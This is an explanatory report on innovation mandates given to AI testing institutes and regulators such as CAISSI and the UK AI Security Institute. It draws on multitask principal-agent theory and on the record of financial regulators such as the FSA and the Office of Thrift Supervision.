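# Innovation mandates in AI regulators and government AI safety institutes

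## Innovation mandates and the AI bodies that have them

Many governments ask the public bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) or enforce rules on it to help the AI industry grow as well. An innovation mandate directs one of these oversight bodies to support innovation, growth or competitiveness. One small office in the US Department of Commerce has had its purpose rewritten in this way. In May 2024 it was the US AI Safety Institute, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave it two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. NIST now describes the office as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" on its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the office's present name.

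Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute once, in June 2025, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A September 2026 order by President Trump then replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the US Department of Commerce notes in *Super Intelligence*. The institute's newer name follows that order and does not signal a new task.

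The office's 2024 and current missions overlap. The 2024 strategy also aimed at "responsible AI innovation", according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), and CAISI still has the job of evaluating models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But the 2024 mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, whereas NIST now directs the office to focus on "demonstrable risks" and on capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST also asks the office to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

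Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the core mission continuing under a new name, in a statement published for the group by Chris MacKenzie. The trade outlet FedScoop judged the office's main role to be about the same. All three based their views on wording in the first weeks, before the renamed office had much of a record.

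### Promotion and protection

Promotion means helping an industry grow. Protection means guarding the public against its harms. A body that has both tasks has a dual mandate.

The two tasks often support each other. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw before a model's release spares the public an accident and the developer a scandal. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that people and firms will not adopt AI that they do not trust, so the economic gains depend on managing the risks. The European Commission says in *AI Act*, its overview of the EU's main AI law, that the law and the support schemes around it are meant to secure safety and fundamental rights while also strengthening investment and innovation.

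Promoting AI and protecting against its harms conflict when protection takes time or money. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. The figures don't measure whether the delays prevented any harm, but a body with a duty to promote AI would have to treat the delays as a drawback, while a body with only a protective task could ignore them.

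### Five strengths of mandate

Innovation mandates vary widely in how strictly they bind. Suppose a regulator is considering an order requiring every firm that offers a chatbot to children to pay for an outside safety test before launch. The order would prevent some harm, but small firms would struggle to afford the test.

If the mandate appears only in the regulator's mission statement, the order can go ahead as drafted, because no court will enforce a mission statement. Any effect the mandate has comes through the people the regulator hires and the projects its managers choose.

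A steer is a minister's written statement of priorities to a formally independent regulator. After a steer in favour of growth, the regulator's officials can still make an order, but they should expect to explain it to a minister who has a say over their budget and their next chair.

A duty to have regard is a legal duty to consider something when making a decision, without having to achieve it. The growth duty, which applies to many UK regulators, is one example. Officials must weigh an order's effect on growth and record that they did so, but they may then make the order anyway. A firm that challenges them in court will do better by showing that they never considered growth than by arguing that they gave it too little weight.

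A secondary objective goes further, because a body must pursue it, but only as far as its primary objectives allow. If a cheaper test would protect children equally well, the officials have to choose it, but they may not accept a test that protects children less well. Britain's financial regulators have had a secondary objective for growth and competitiveness since 2023.

With an equal objective there is no ranking, so the officials may accept some extra harm to children in return for enough growth, and could even drop the order altogether. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed and licensed nuclear power until 1974, came close to having equal objectives. The EU's AI Act is harder to classify. Its first article lists supporting innovation among the law's purposes, alongside a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, and that phrase may or may not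 imply a ranking.

This scale measures legal force, which may be a poor guide to practical effect. CAISI's mandate was of the weakest kind, a statement by a cabinet secretary. Yet a March briefing listed the "diffusion and adoption" of AI throughout the US economy first among the center's five focus areas, and secure deployment fourth (NIST, 2026). The order of a list on a slide is weak evidence of how the center spends its money or staff time. Still, a minister who controls an office directly can redirect it without a statute, while a statutory duty to have regard may change very little inside an independent regulator that has already settled its approach.

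### Regulators and testing institutes

A regulator has legal powers to make or enforce rules. A testing institute is a government body that evaluates AI models but cannot compel developers or block a release. CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, are both testing institutes. They do much of their most valuable work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They try to do pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before release, while the developer can still fix any problems.

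An institute without the power to compel testing needs the developer's consent, which gives it a reason to keep industry content, whatever its mandate contains. If it publishes a blunt report or leaks information, it might lose access to the next model. Its staff could therefore become careful about what they publish and when, even without pressure from ministers to support growth. Developers have a reason to cooperate too, because governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that they cannot get elsewhere. A developer may want the test as much as the institute does.

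AISI's access to new models proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

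The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had worked with the developers and the US to "retain access", and that AISI's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access had in fact lapsed, so "retain" was not quite accurate. In the same statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan argued that the state cannot rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks, though the government was relying solely on them for access to the models.

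The interruption came from a foreign government with security concerns. Nothing in the episode suggests that AISI had softened a finding, or that a developer was punishing it for one. But the episode does show that an institute can lose its main source of evidence overnight, with no legal remedy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew that conclusion in November. It said that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed the lack of a statutory power of access, and of a power to halt deployment, among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

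The government had already tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. On Smith's hostile reading, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Such powers would belong to the government and would not by themselves make AISI a regulator.

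Weak access can also indirectly lead an institute to take on promotional work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer count on early access, so it should find other ways to be useful, such as helping British firms that test and certify AI become trusted suppliers. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They concede that the role is outside AISI's present remit and would need a political decision. The conflict of interest would be milder than if AISI helped model developers, but AISI would still have a stake in the success of companies whose work it should be able to criticise.

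CAISSI also depends on consent. NIST directs it to make voluntary agreements with developers, and the wider US framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The White House finalised that framework in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and test them without permission. NIST lists several evaluations of such models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. An institute in this position can be harshest about the companies whose goodwill it does not need, and in the US case those are also the companies it treats as adversaries under its mission. If CAISSI is tougher on Chinese models than on American ones, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is its mission or its need for American developers' cooperation.

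### The main bodies

The table lists seven bodies, or groups of bodies, whose work covers AI. Three are UK regulators with older, broader remits: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. They deal with AI only where it involves personal data, markets or online content. Several entries in the second column are new because the UK government broke up its technology department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

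| Body | Parent department | Legal powers | Protective task | Source of the innovation mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | None; developers share models voluntarily | Study the risks of advanced AI; develop and test mitigations | None in its mission; a ministerial press release of February 2025 links it to AI uptake and growth |
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements | Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security | The Commerce Secretary's statement of June 2025, and the mission that NIST publishes |
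| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Demand information, evaluate models, order their restriction or withdrawal, fine developers | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Article 1 of the AI Act; the Commission decision of January 2024 that created the Office |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Differs by member state | Inspect, order correction or withdrawal, fine | Enforce the Act's bans and its rules on high-risk uses | Article 57 of the AI Act, on regulatory sandboxes |
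| ICO (UK) | Independent; DSIT was its sponsor until July 2026 | Demand information, order firms to stop using data, fine | Protect personal data | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a duty to have regard to innovation; the growth duty |
| CMA (UK) | Independent; the business department is its sponsor | Investigate, block mergers, fine | Protect competition and consumers | Ministers' strategic steer of May 2025 |
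| Ofcom (UK) | Independent; the culture and digital department covers its field | Demand information, fine, seek court orders against services | Protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content | Communications Act 2003, section 3, a duty to have regard to innovation; the growth duty |

The innovation mandate of the EU's national authorities comes from regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms develop or test a product with a regulator's guidance, sometimes under relaxed rules.

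Any innovation mandate at the two testing institutes rests on a minister's words rather than a statute. Lutnick promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in a press release, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a weaker claim to a mandate. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and does not include growth. The government has nonetheless linked the institute to growth. DSIT announced the institute's new name in a press release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), and predicted that the institute would raise public confidence and so drive the uptake of AI. Since July 2026 the institute has belonged to the Cabinet Office, where the government has also made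 AI adoption across the civil service a priority. Whether these links amount to a mandate is debatable. They are at most a very weak one, which makes AISI a useful comparison for CAISI.

### A question that evidence can answer

Disputes about innovation mandates tend to focus on wording, as the first reactions to CAISI did. A better question is whether an oversight body with such a mandate looks for fewer risks, finds less, publishes less or acts less often than it would without one.

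Each part needs its own evidence. The risks a body looks for appear in its work plans and in the list of dangers it tests for. What it finds is harder to judge from outside, because the number of flaws depends on access and on the models themselves, as well as on effort. Publications are easy to count, but the total can mislead. NIST's list for the US office continues without a gap through the office's three names, but counting its entries would give a guide to evaluation methods the same weight as a critical report on an American model. A regulator acts through orders and fines. A testing institute can issue neither, so the nearest equivalent is the number of flaws that developers fixed after a warning.

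The harder problem is finding a comparison, because nobody can observe the same body without its mandate. Researchers have to use the body's own earlier record, a similar body elsewhere, or older regulators in other industries, and each can mislead. When DSIT renamed AISI in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers gave security as the reason, and the British institute had no innovation mandate in its mission. A few months later, the US office acquired a mission that no longer mentioned individual rights. Some of the American narrowing might well have happened without an innovation mandate, so comparing the US office only with its own earlier record could overstate the mandate's effect.

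CAISI may find dangers that a stricter institute would miss for lack of access, if developers are more willing to share their models with an office they regard as their own point of contact in Washington.

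## How a second goal changes what an overseer does

Ministers and legislatures can't watch everything an oversight body does, so they judge it by the results they can see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the general problem, in which a principal gives an agent several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. It begins with schools, where opponents of paying teachers by test scores argue that teachers will spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover, and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Even conscientious teachers might do this, because their hours are limited and only the time they spend on tested skills earns extra pay.

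### One pool of effort

Suppose an agent has two tasks, and the principal can measure only one. In the simplest version of the model, the burden of the work depends on the agent's total effort, so an extra hour is equally burdensome on either task. If the principal rewards measured results, the agent puts all its effort into the measurable task, because work on the other earns no reward.

A bigger reward for the measured task draws more effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the principal does best to pay a flat wage and not reward results. The proof assumes that people will do some work willingly without a bonus, and will divide it between the tasks as the principal asks. A principal can therefore encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for whatever competes with it. An innovation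 mandate with targets raises the reward for the competing task, so protection could suffer even if the body's protective duties stayed the same.

Real tasks seldom compete hour for hour, and some help each other. In the general version of the model, the best reward for the measurable task (m) depends on the unmeasurable one (u) through this expression:

Bₘ − Bᵤ × (Cₘᵤ ÷ Cᵤᵤ)

Bₘ and Bᵤ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. Cₘᵤ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and Cᵤᵤ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets costlier as the agent does more of it. Suppose Bₘ is 4 and Bᵤ is 10. If the tasks compete and the ratio Cₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ is 0.5, then Bₘ − BᵤCₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ is −1, and the principal should offer no reward. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the expression equals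 9, and a strong reward makes sense.

Promoting innovation could help or hinder an AI institute's testing. Engineers who have spent weeks looking for flaws in a model may be the best people to help its developer improve it, so each task would make the other easier. But if promotion means trade missions and investment events, it takes staff away from testing.

The principal can also divide the work between two people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one should get the hard-to-measure tasks and the other the easy-to-measure ones. The second person can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks, such as producing quickly and producing well, can't always go to different people.

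### What a minister can count

A minister can count approvals, days spent waiting for a decision, firms helped and investment announced. Nobody can count harms avoided in the same way, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the regulator. A year without accidents may reflect good supervision, a safe industry or luck. Commercial firms have accounting standards, but no framework for judging a regulator's effectiveness is universally accepted, as ANZSOG's *The fatal flaws that stop regulators from succeeding* points out.

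In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) applied the multitask model to US federal agencies and concluded that they will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with a more measurable one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has to make sure that new drugs are safe and effective, which calls for caution, but also give patients access to them quickly.

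Biber argues that this distortion can occur even in an agency that wants exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress is unsure of that and so rewards what it can measure. It does not require lazy officials or capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. The rewards and punishments are cruder than a bonus. Congress can summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing or change the agency's budget and jurisdiction, and the president can block its rules or remove its political appointees. Using these tools takes politicians' time, so a minister with a convenient count of approvals has good reason to rely on that count.

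Ranking the goals only partly helps. Congress told the National Park Service to put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment, but as Biber notes, the agency still has to decide how much tourist development is too much. A regulator with a secondary growth objective faces a similar question.

### Careers and focused missions

Few officials earn bonuses, but most care about promotion and reputation. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard partly to convince outsiders of their ability. Having several missions weakens that motive. The problem is worse when the missions are fuzzy, because outsiders who don't know which goal an official was pursuing learn little about the official's ability from the results. The model also predicts that politicians will give such agencies less autonomy. Specialisation strengthens officials'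 incentives.

Tirole returned to the subject in *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), when campaigners wanted central banks and competition authorities to take on climate change and inequality. He mostly advises keeping missions narrow, since an agency with many goals is harder to hold to account for any of them. He draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought agencies should define a few critical tasks and resist most new ones, above all those that compete with the core work. But Tirole accepts that an agency may sometimes have to act when a government has failed to.

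### Do agencies with several purposes perform worse?

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) tested the claim on 144 US federal agencies. It used scores from the White House budget office, which rated almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008 on how far it met its goals. Carrigan classed 38 of the agencies as multiple-purpose regulators because they ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. These 38 averaged 47.9 points out of 100, against 56.9 for the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and political leanings, and about the same between agencies in the same department.

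But the multiple-purpose agencies did about equally badly at regulation and at their other work, with regulatory programmes averaging 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. That is more consistent with general confusion than with agencies neglecting protection in favour of promotion. It's weak evidence against such neglect, though, because the scores measured success against goals that an agency had set down and an examiner could rate. If an agency neglected its least measurable protective work, the scores might not reflect it. The ratings also had a political tilt, with more conservative agencies scoring higher under a Republican administration. And the "other" programmes included many kinds of work besides promoting an industry.

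Confusion among staff explained part of the performance gap. In the multiple-purpose agencies, 29% of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the book that grew out of Carrigan's study, attributes much of the gap that remained after accounting for this confusion to a dilemma. An agency can reduce confusion by putting its conflicting functions in separate divisions, but the divisions then stop sharing information, which may have been the reason for combining the functions.

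Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. This suggests that the number of goals matters less than whom they affect. An AI body that must help model developers grow while also policing their products has this conflict, but one that polices developers and promotes AI training in schools may not.

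The 2012 study weighed several explanations for why legislatures keep creating combined agencies if the combination causes trouble. They may do it by accident, since voters reward politicians for announcing policies and pay little attention to which agency carries them out. They may do it deliberately, as the political scientist Terry Moe has suggested, because a slow and muddled agency is easier for politicians to control. Or a combined agency may perform badly but still better than separate agencies would, if its tasks need close coordination.

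Carrigan puts most weight on coordination. A formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that combining competing missions can work better than separating them, and that coordination becomes more important just when confusion over priorities does the most damage. So a low average score does not show that splitting an agency would improve it. Politicians may join agencies to improve coordination, split them after one goal suffers, and later join them again. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, in its review of the book, describes this cycle as repetitive and costly.

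### The case for a second goal

A body that has only a protective task can err by letting through a product that does serious harm, or by holding back one that would have done far more good than harm. Letting through a harmful product leads to victims, headlines and an inquiry. The people who lose from a wrongful refusal usually never find out. When a patient dies while a regulator is still reviewing a useful drug, people blame the disease, and no one notices that a company was never founded. Officials who want to protect their careers will therefore refuse too often and take too long, even if they are honest and able.

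The multitask model supports this argument and the case for narrow missions equally well. In this argument, everybody can see an accident, but lost benefits go unmeasured. Which of the two officials neglect depends on what their superiors notice. In quiet years, superiors may notice approvals and investment, but after a disaster they will notice the harm.

A second goal can correct excessive caution by making officials answer for what is lost when they refuse something. They have to estimate the loss and give reasons for the refusal, and the people who lose from it have grounds to complain. Legal scholars have defended wider mandates with similar arguments. Lee (2016) warns that an agency devoted to its core mission will pay selective attention to what it sees. Persad, in *Beyond Administrative Tunnel Vision*, argues that officials should not ignore effects outside their own policy area,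 and suggests more tentatively that they should not even prioritize their own area.

Contact with industry can also make an overseer better informed. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) lists shared information and less duplication among the benefits of combining missions. Defenders of the US Federal Reserve's dual role similarly argued after the financial crisis that its dealings with banks brought in data and expertise. Staff who help firms launch products can learn how the technology works, which tests are practical and which problems the firms' engineers worry about.

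The argument from information is stronger for a testing institute, which relies on developers' consent, than for a regulator that can demand documents and so learn a good deal without promoting developers. The argument about caution depends on the body, because a second goal would improve an overcautious one but could make a lax one worse. The theory alone doesn't show which kind a given AI body is.

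### A worked example

Suppose a body must decide whether a company should release a product now or wait. Let p be the chance that release causes serious harm, H the cost of that harm, B the benefit of release, and w the weight the body gives to that benefit. It delays the release when

p × H > w × B

or, put another way, when p is greater than w × B ÷ H. Let H be 200 and B be 10, in millions of pounds. If the body gives benefits half weight (w = 0.5), it delays any release with a risk above 2.5%. At full weight (w = 1) the threshold is 5%, and at double weight (w = 2) it is 10%.

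| Chance of harm (p) | Expected harm (p × H) | Benefit minus expected harm | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | +6 | Release | Release | Release |
| 4% | 8 | +2 | Delay | Release | Release |
| 8% | 16 | −6 | Delay | Delay | Release |
| 12% | 24 | −14 | Delay | Delay | Delay |

An innovation mandate that raises w from 0.5 to 1 changes the decision only for risks between 2.5% and 5%. The product with a 4% risk goes ahead, for an expected gain of £2 million. If the mandate raises w from 1 to 2, the product with an 8% risk goes ahead, for an expected loss of £6 million. Supporters and critics of innovation mandates could both accept this arithmetic, but they would disagree about whether a typical regulator starts with a w of 0.5 or 1, and about how far the mandate moves it.

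The formula assumes that delay prevents all of the harm and forfeits all of the benefit. A short pause for testing usually prevents only some of the harm and forfeits only some of the benefit. If a pause forfeits a tenth of the benefit and prevents half of the harm, it is worthwhile at full weight whenever the risk is above 1%. A body could therefore take growth seriously and still insist on quick tests for products that it would not hold back for a year.

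A testing institute makes a similar choice when it decides whether to advise a developer to wait. In both cases, officials rarely know p to within a few percentage points. Suppose the evidence puts it somewhere between 1% and 8%, and everyone agrees to give benefits full weight. An official who settles on 4% will favour release and one who settles on 6% will favour delay, and both can defend their figure. A minister who wants a faster decision can get one by asking whether 6% is really the best estimate, without asking for a lower standard of safety. If the evidence put the risk between 1% and 2%, the choice of estimate wouldn't affect the decision, because the product would go ahead even if benefits were given half weight.

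The size of the harm, H, is just as open to argument. At full weight, the threshold is 10% if H is 100 and 1% if H is 1,000. Honest experts could disagree by more than a factor of ten about the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened.

This uncertainty also limits the effect of ranking goals in law. In principle, a secondary growth objective should not move the threshold at all. But officials still have to estimate the risk and decide how much protection is enough, and the wish for growth could affect both judgments.

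### Three channels to test

A second goal might change how an overseer weighs competing considerations, how much effort it puts into finding facts, or how open it is to outside pressure. Each change would leave different evidence.

If the weights change, officials reach a different decision on the same facts. To test for this, a researcher could compare similar cases from before and after the mandate, along with the body's published reasons. Decisions in borderline cases should change, as in the table's 4% case, while those in clear cases stay the same. The new weights should apply to every firm alike. The legislature may have intended this kind of change, and officials can defend it openly.

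Reduced fact-finding is harder to spot from the decisions, because each one may fit the evidence on file even though the overseer has gathered less of it. For example, a product might have two possible failures, each adding about 4 percentage points to the risk. A full set of tests would find both and put the risk near 8%, but a shorter set might find only one and put it at 4%, which is low enough for release at full weight. The signs are fewer hours of testing, fewer specialists, a narrower list of dangers and more surprises after release.

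Whether having little evidence favours industry depends on what happens when the overseer does nothing. Products such as new drugs need a licence, so a shortage of reviewers makes companies wait longer. AI developers in Britain and America need no such licence, so if the two governments' institutes test less, they raise fewer objections.

Pressure from politicians and companies can affect both the weight an overseer gives each goal and its fact-finding. An innovation mandate gives a minister or a company a respectable argument for leniency in a particular case. Tirole reports a related fear that giving competition authorities wider objectives would let firms exaggerate the social benefits of their mergers and cartels. If pressure is influencing an overseer, its decisions would probably depend on who asks and when. It might change its mind after a minister's call, or treat a well-connected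 firm more gently than a small one with the same product.

Carrigan found that outside forces often determine which of an agency's missions comes first. At the US offshore drilling regulator, political pressure and public opinion did more than internal conflict to put development ahead of safety. Pressure can also push an agency towards protection, particularly after an accident.

How much a body yields to pressure should depend on its independence. Carrigan and Poole list the usual protections, such as fixed terms, fee income and limits on dismissal, but stress that formal independence can differ from independence in practice. They also note that a regulator insulated from politicians may be more exposed to capture by industry. If a mandate works mainly through pressure, it should have less effect where ministers can't easily dismiss the body's leaders.

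## The record of financial regulators told to promote their industry

Financial regulators had innovation mandates long before AI bodies did, and some of their failures were expensive enough to be documented in detail. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks, insurers and brokers until 2013. Section 2 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave it four objectives: market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. It also required the FSA to have regard to seven considerations, including "the desirability of facilitating innovation" and of maintaining the UK's competitive position.

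As written, this mandate was weak. Innovation and competitiveness ranked below the FSA's four objectives, in a list that included the efficient use of its own resources. The duty covered only the FSA's rules, codes, guidance and general policies, so it did not require supervisors to consider London's competitiveness when deciding how hard to press a particular bank. But financial stability was not one of the four objectives either, and Parliament did not add it until 2010.

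### The FSA before the crisis

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008. The UK government put £45.5 billion into the bank to prevent its collapse, and by December 2011 that stake was worth about £20 billion. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a report by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), found that the bank's supervision team had six people in August 2007, relied heavily on assurances from the bank's managers, and did not see it as their job to question its strategy. The FSA also gave firms that cooperated and had good controls a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision. RBS received it in 2006 and again in October 2007.

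Ministers wanted supervision of this kind. In May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That month the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was holding back innovation and business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, replied in a letter that the FSA was proportionate and had only six people supervising HSBC, a fraction of what American regulators would use for a bank of that size. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. Six years later the FSA called the same staffing level "severely deficient".

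The two main official accounts differ on how far politics was to blame. In *The Turner Review* (2009), McCarthy's successor, Adair Turner, called "light touch" something of a caricature. He attributed the FSA's past approach to a belief that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers are better placed than its regulator to judge its risks. He did not mention the competitiveness duty or pressure from ministers in that explanation, but in an interview for Prospect's *Shrinking the City* he described "clear pressure on the FSA at times" to go easy on the City. The FSA's leadership told MPs much the same in February 2009, when, according to The Independent, they said the political pressure had been to ask why supervisors were looking into banks' strategies at all.

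The FSA's 2011 report describes the political context and contains the most direct official criticism of the mandate, though the criticism is brief. The FSA listed four conditions under which its managers had worked: deficient global standards, a consensus that financial innovation had made the system safer, an enormous range of responsibilities, and a strong focus on competitiveness, which it said "reflected in part" the statutory duty. It also judged that its own supervision had contributed less to the bank's failure than the rules on capital and liquidity had.

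The FSA was writing about its own failure and had a reason to share the blame, and the politicians who quoted its report had their own motives. Mark Hoban, a Conservative Treasury minister, used it against the previous Labour government, describing that government's approach as "political dogma at the cost of prudential regulation" in the *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury Mark Hoban MP*. Brown's speech and McCarthy's letter are better evidence because they date from before anybody had a failure to explain. They show pressure and a regulator eager to satisfy it, but not that the pressure depended on a clause in an Act. A Chancellor who wanted a limited touch could have asked for one without the clause, though the clause made the request harder to refuse.

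The FSA's supervision also changed a good deal while the clause stayed the same. After the insurer Equitable Life's troubles, the FSA tightened its supervision of insurers between 2002 and 2004, and Turner credits those changes with helping insurers through the crisis. From 2007 it did the same with banks. By December 2011, when the competitiveness duty was still in force, it had 23 people supervising RBS and was challenging banks' decisions much more readily. So the duty did not prevent tough supervision once a scandal or crisis had changed expectations of the regulator.

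Before 2007 the FSA gave much of its attention to another protective task, the fair treatment of customers, which a run of mis-selling scandals had made the priority. The same supervisors handled both this and the soundness of banks. Of the 61 major topics the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007, one related to bank soundness. The multitask model predicts this when one harm is visible and the other isn't, but here both tasks were protective, so a regulator can neglect a rare disaster even without an innovation mandate.

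### A mandate that came back

The *Financial Services Act 2012* renamed the FSA as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and replaced the sections that set out its duties. A new Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took over responsibility for the soundness of banks. The regulators no longer had a duty concerning competitiveness until 2023, when both received their current secondary objective for growth and international competitiveness.

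The FCA and PRA's lesser duties currently require them to consider a long list of principles and ministerial recommendations, and to document their analysis of each one, whenever they make rules or set general policy. Under plans in HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2026), they would instead consider the list when they write a long-term strategy, at least once every five years. They would keep their secondary objective.

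The Treasury's reason is that the documentation takes a lot of work and is of little use to people judging the regulators' performance. If so, a duty to have regard can end up as paperwork, which would fit the view that it is a weak mandate. Of those who answered the question, 38% supported the change, 35% supported it with concerns and 26% opposed it. Some charities and advocacy groups feared it would weaken consumer protection, which the government denies. Trade bodies and financial firms submitted 36 of the 43 responses to the consultation as a whole.

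The Treasury also plans to shorten the legal deadlines for approvals. The regulators would have four months instead of six to decide on a complete application from a new firm, and two months instead of three to approve a senior manager. Only one respondent objected that faster decisions would be less thorough. Both changes need primary legislation. The shorter deadlines may well affect officials' daily work more than the relaxed duty would, because missed deadlines are easy to count and the duty is hard to measure.

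### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Even without a competitiveness clause, a regulator in the United States could have a strong interest in pleasing its industry. A bank could switch between the country's several bank regulators by changing its charter, the licence under which it operated. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, savings institutions that specialised in housing loans. It relied on fees from them, so its income fell when a thrift left and rose when one joined.

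Countrywide Financial, a big mortgage lender, switched regulators in 2007. One of its previous regulators had been scrutinising the property valuations behind its loans, and another disliked a risky type of mortgage it sold. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), a study of American bank supervision, reports that the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission linked the switch to that scrutiny.

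Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008, in what remains the largest bank failure in US history. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, a congressional investigation put much of the blame on corrective action that came too late, after inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits. The failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the OTS.

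The delay is well established, but its cause is less clear. Fees alone can't explain it, because the FSA also charged fees, and fee income is a common protection against political interference. But British banks had no rival domestic regulator to move to. The OTS had a reason to be accommodating because it relied on fees from institutions that could switch to another regulator.

### Same banks, different supervisors

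A bank's freedom to choose its regulator also makes regulators hard to compare. If banks under a lenient regulator fail more often, the leniency may be to blame, or risky banks may have chosen that regulator. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing how state and federal supervisors treat the same bank. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow a timetable, so the change of supervisor is unrelated to the bank's condition.

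Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Both sets of supervisors use the same scale and are supposed to apply the same standards. The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, and the 2013 draft reports who changed the ratings.

| Supervisors taking turns | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
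|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and states | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the study | 62% | 45% |

If the two sides had been equally strict, each figure would have been close to 50%. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. The true difference may be larger, because banks had a reason to tidy their books before the stricter examiner arrived.

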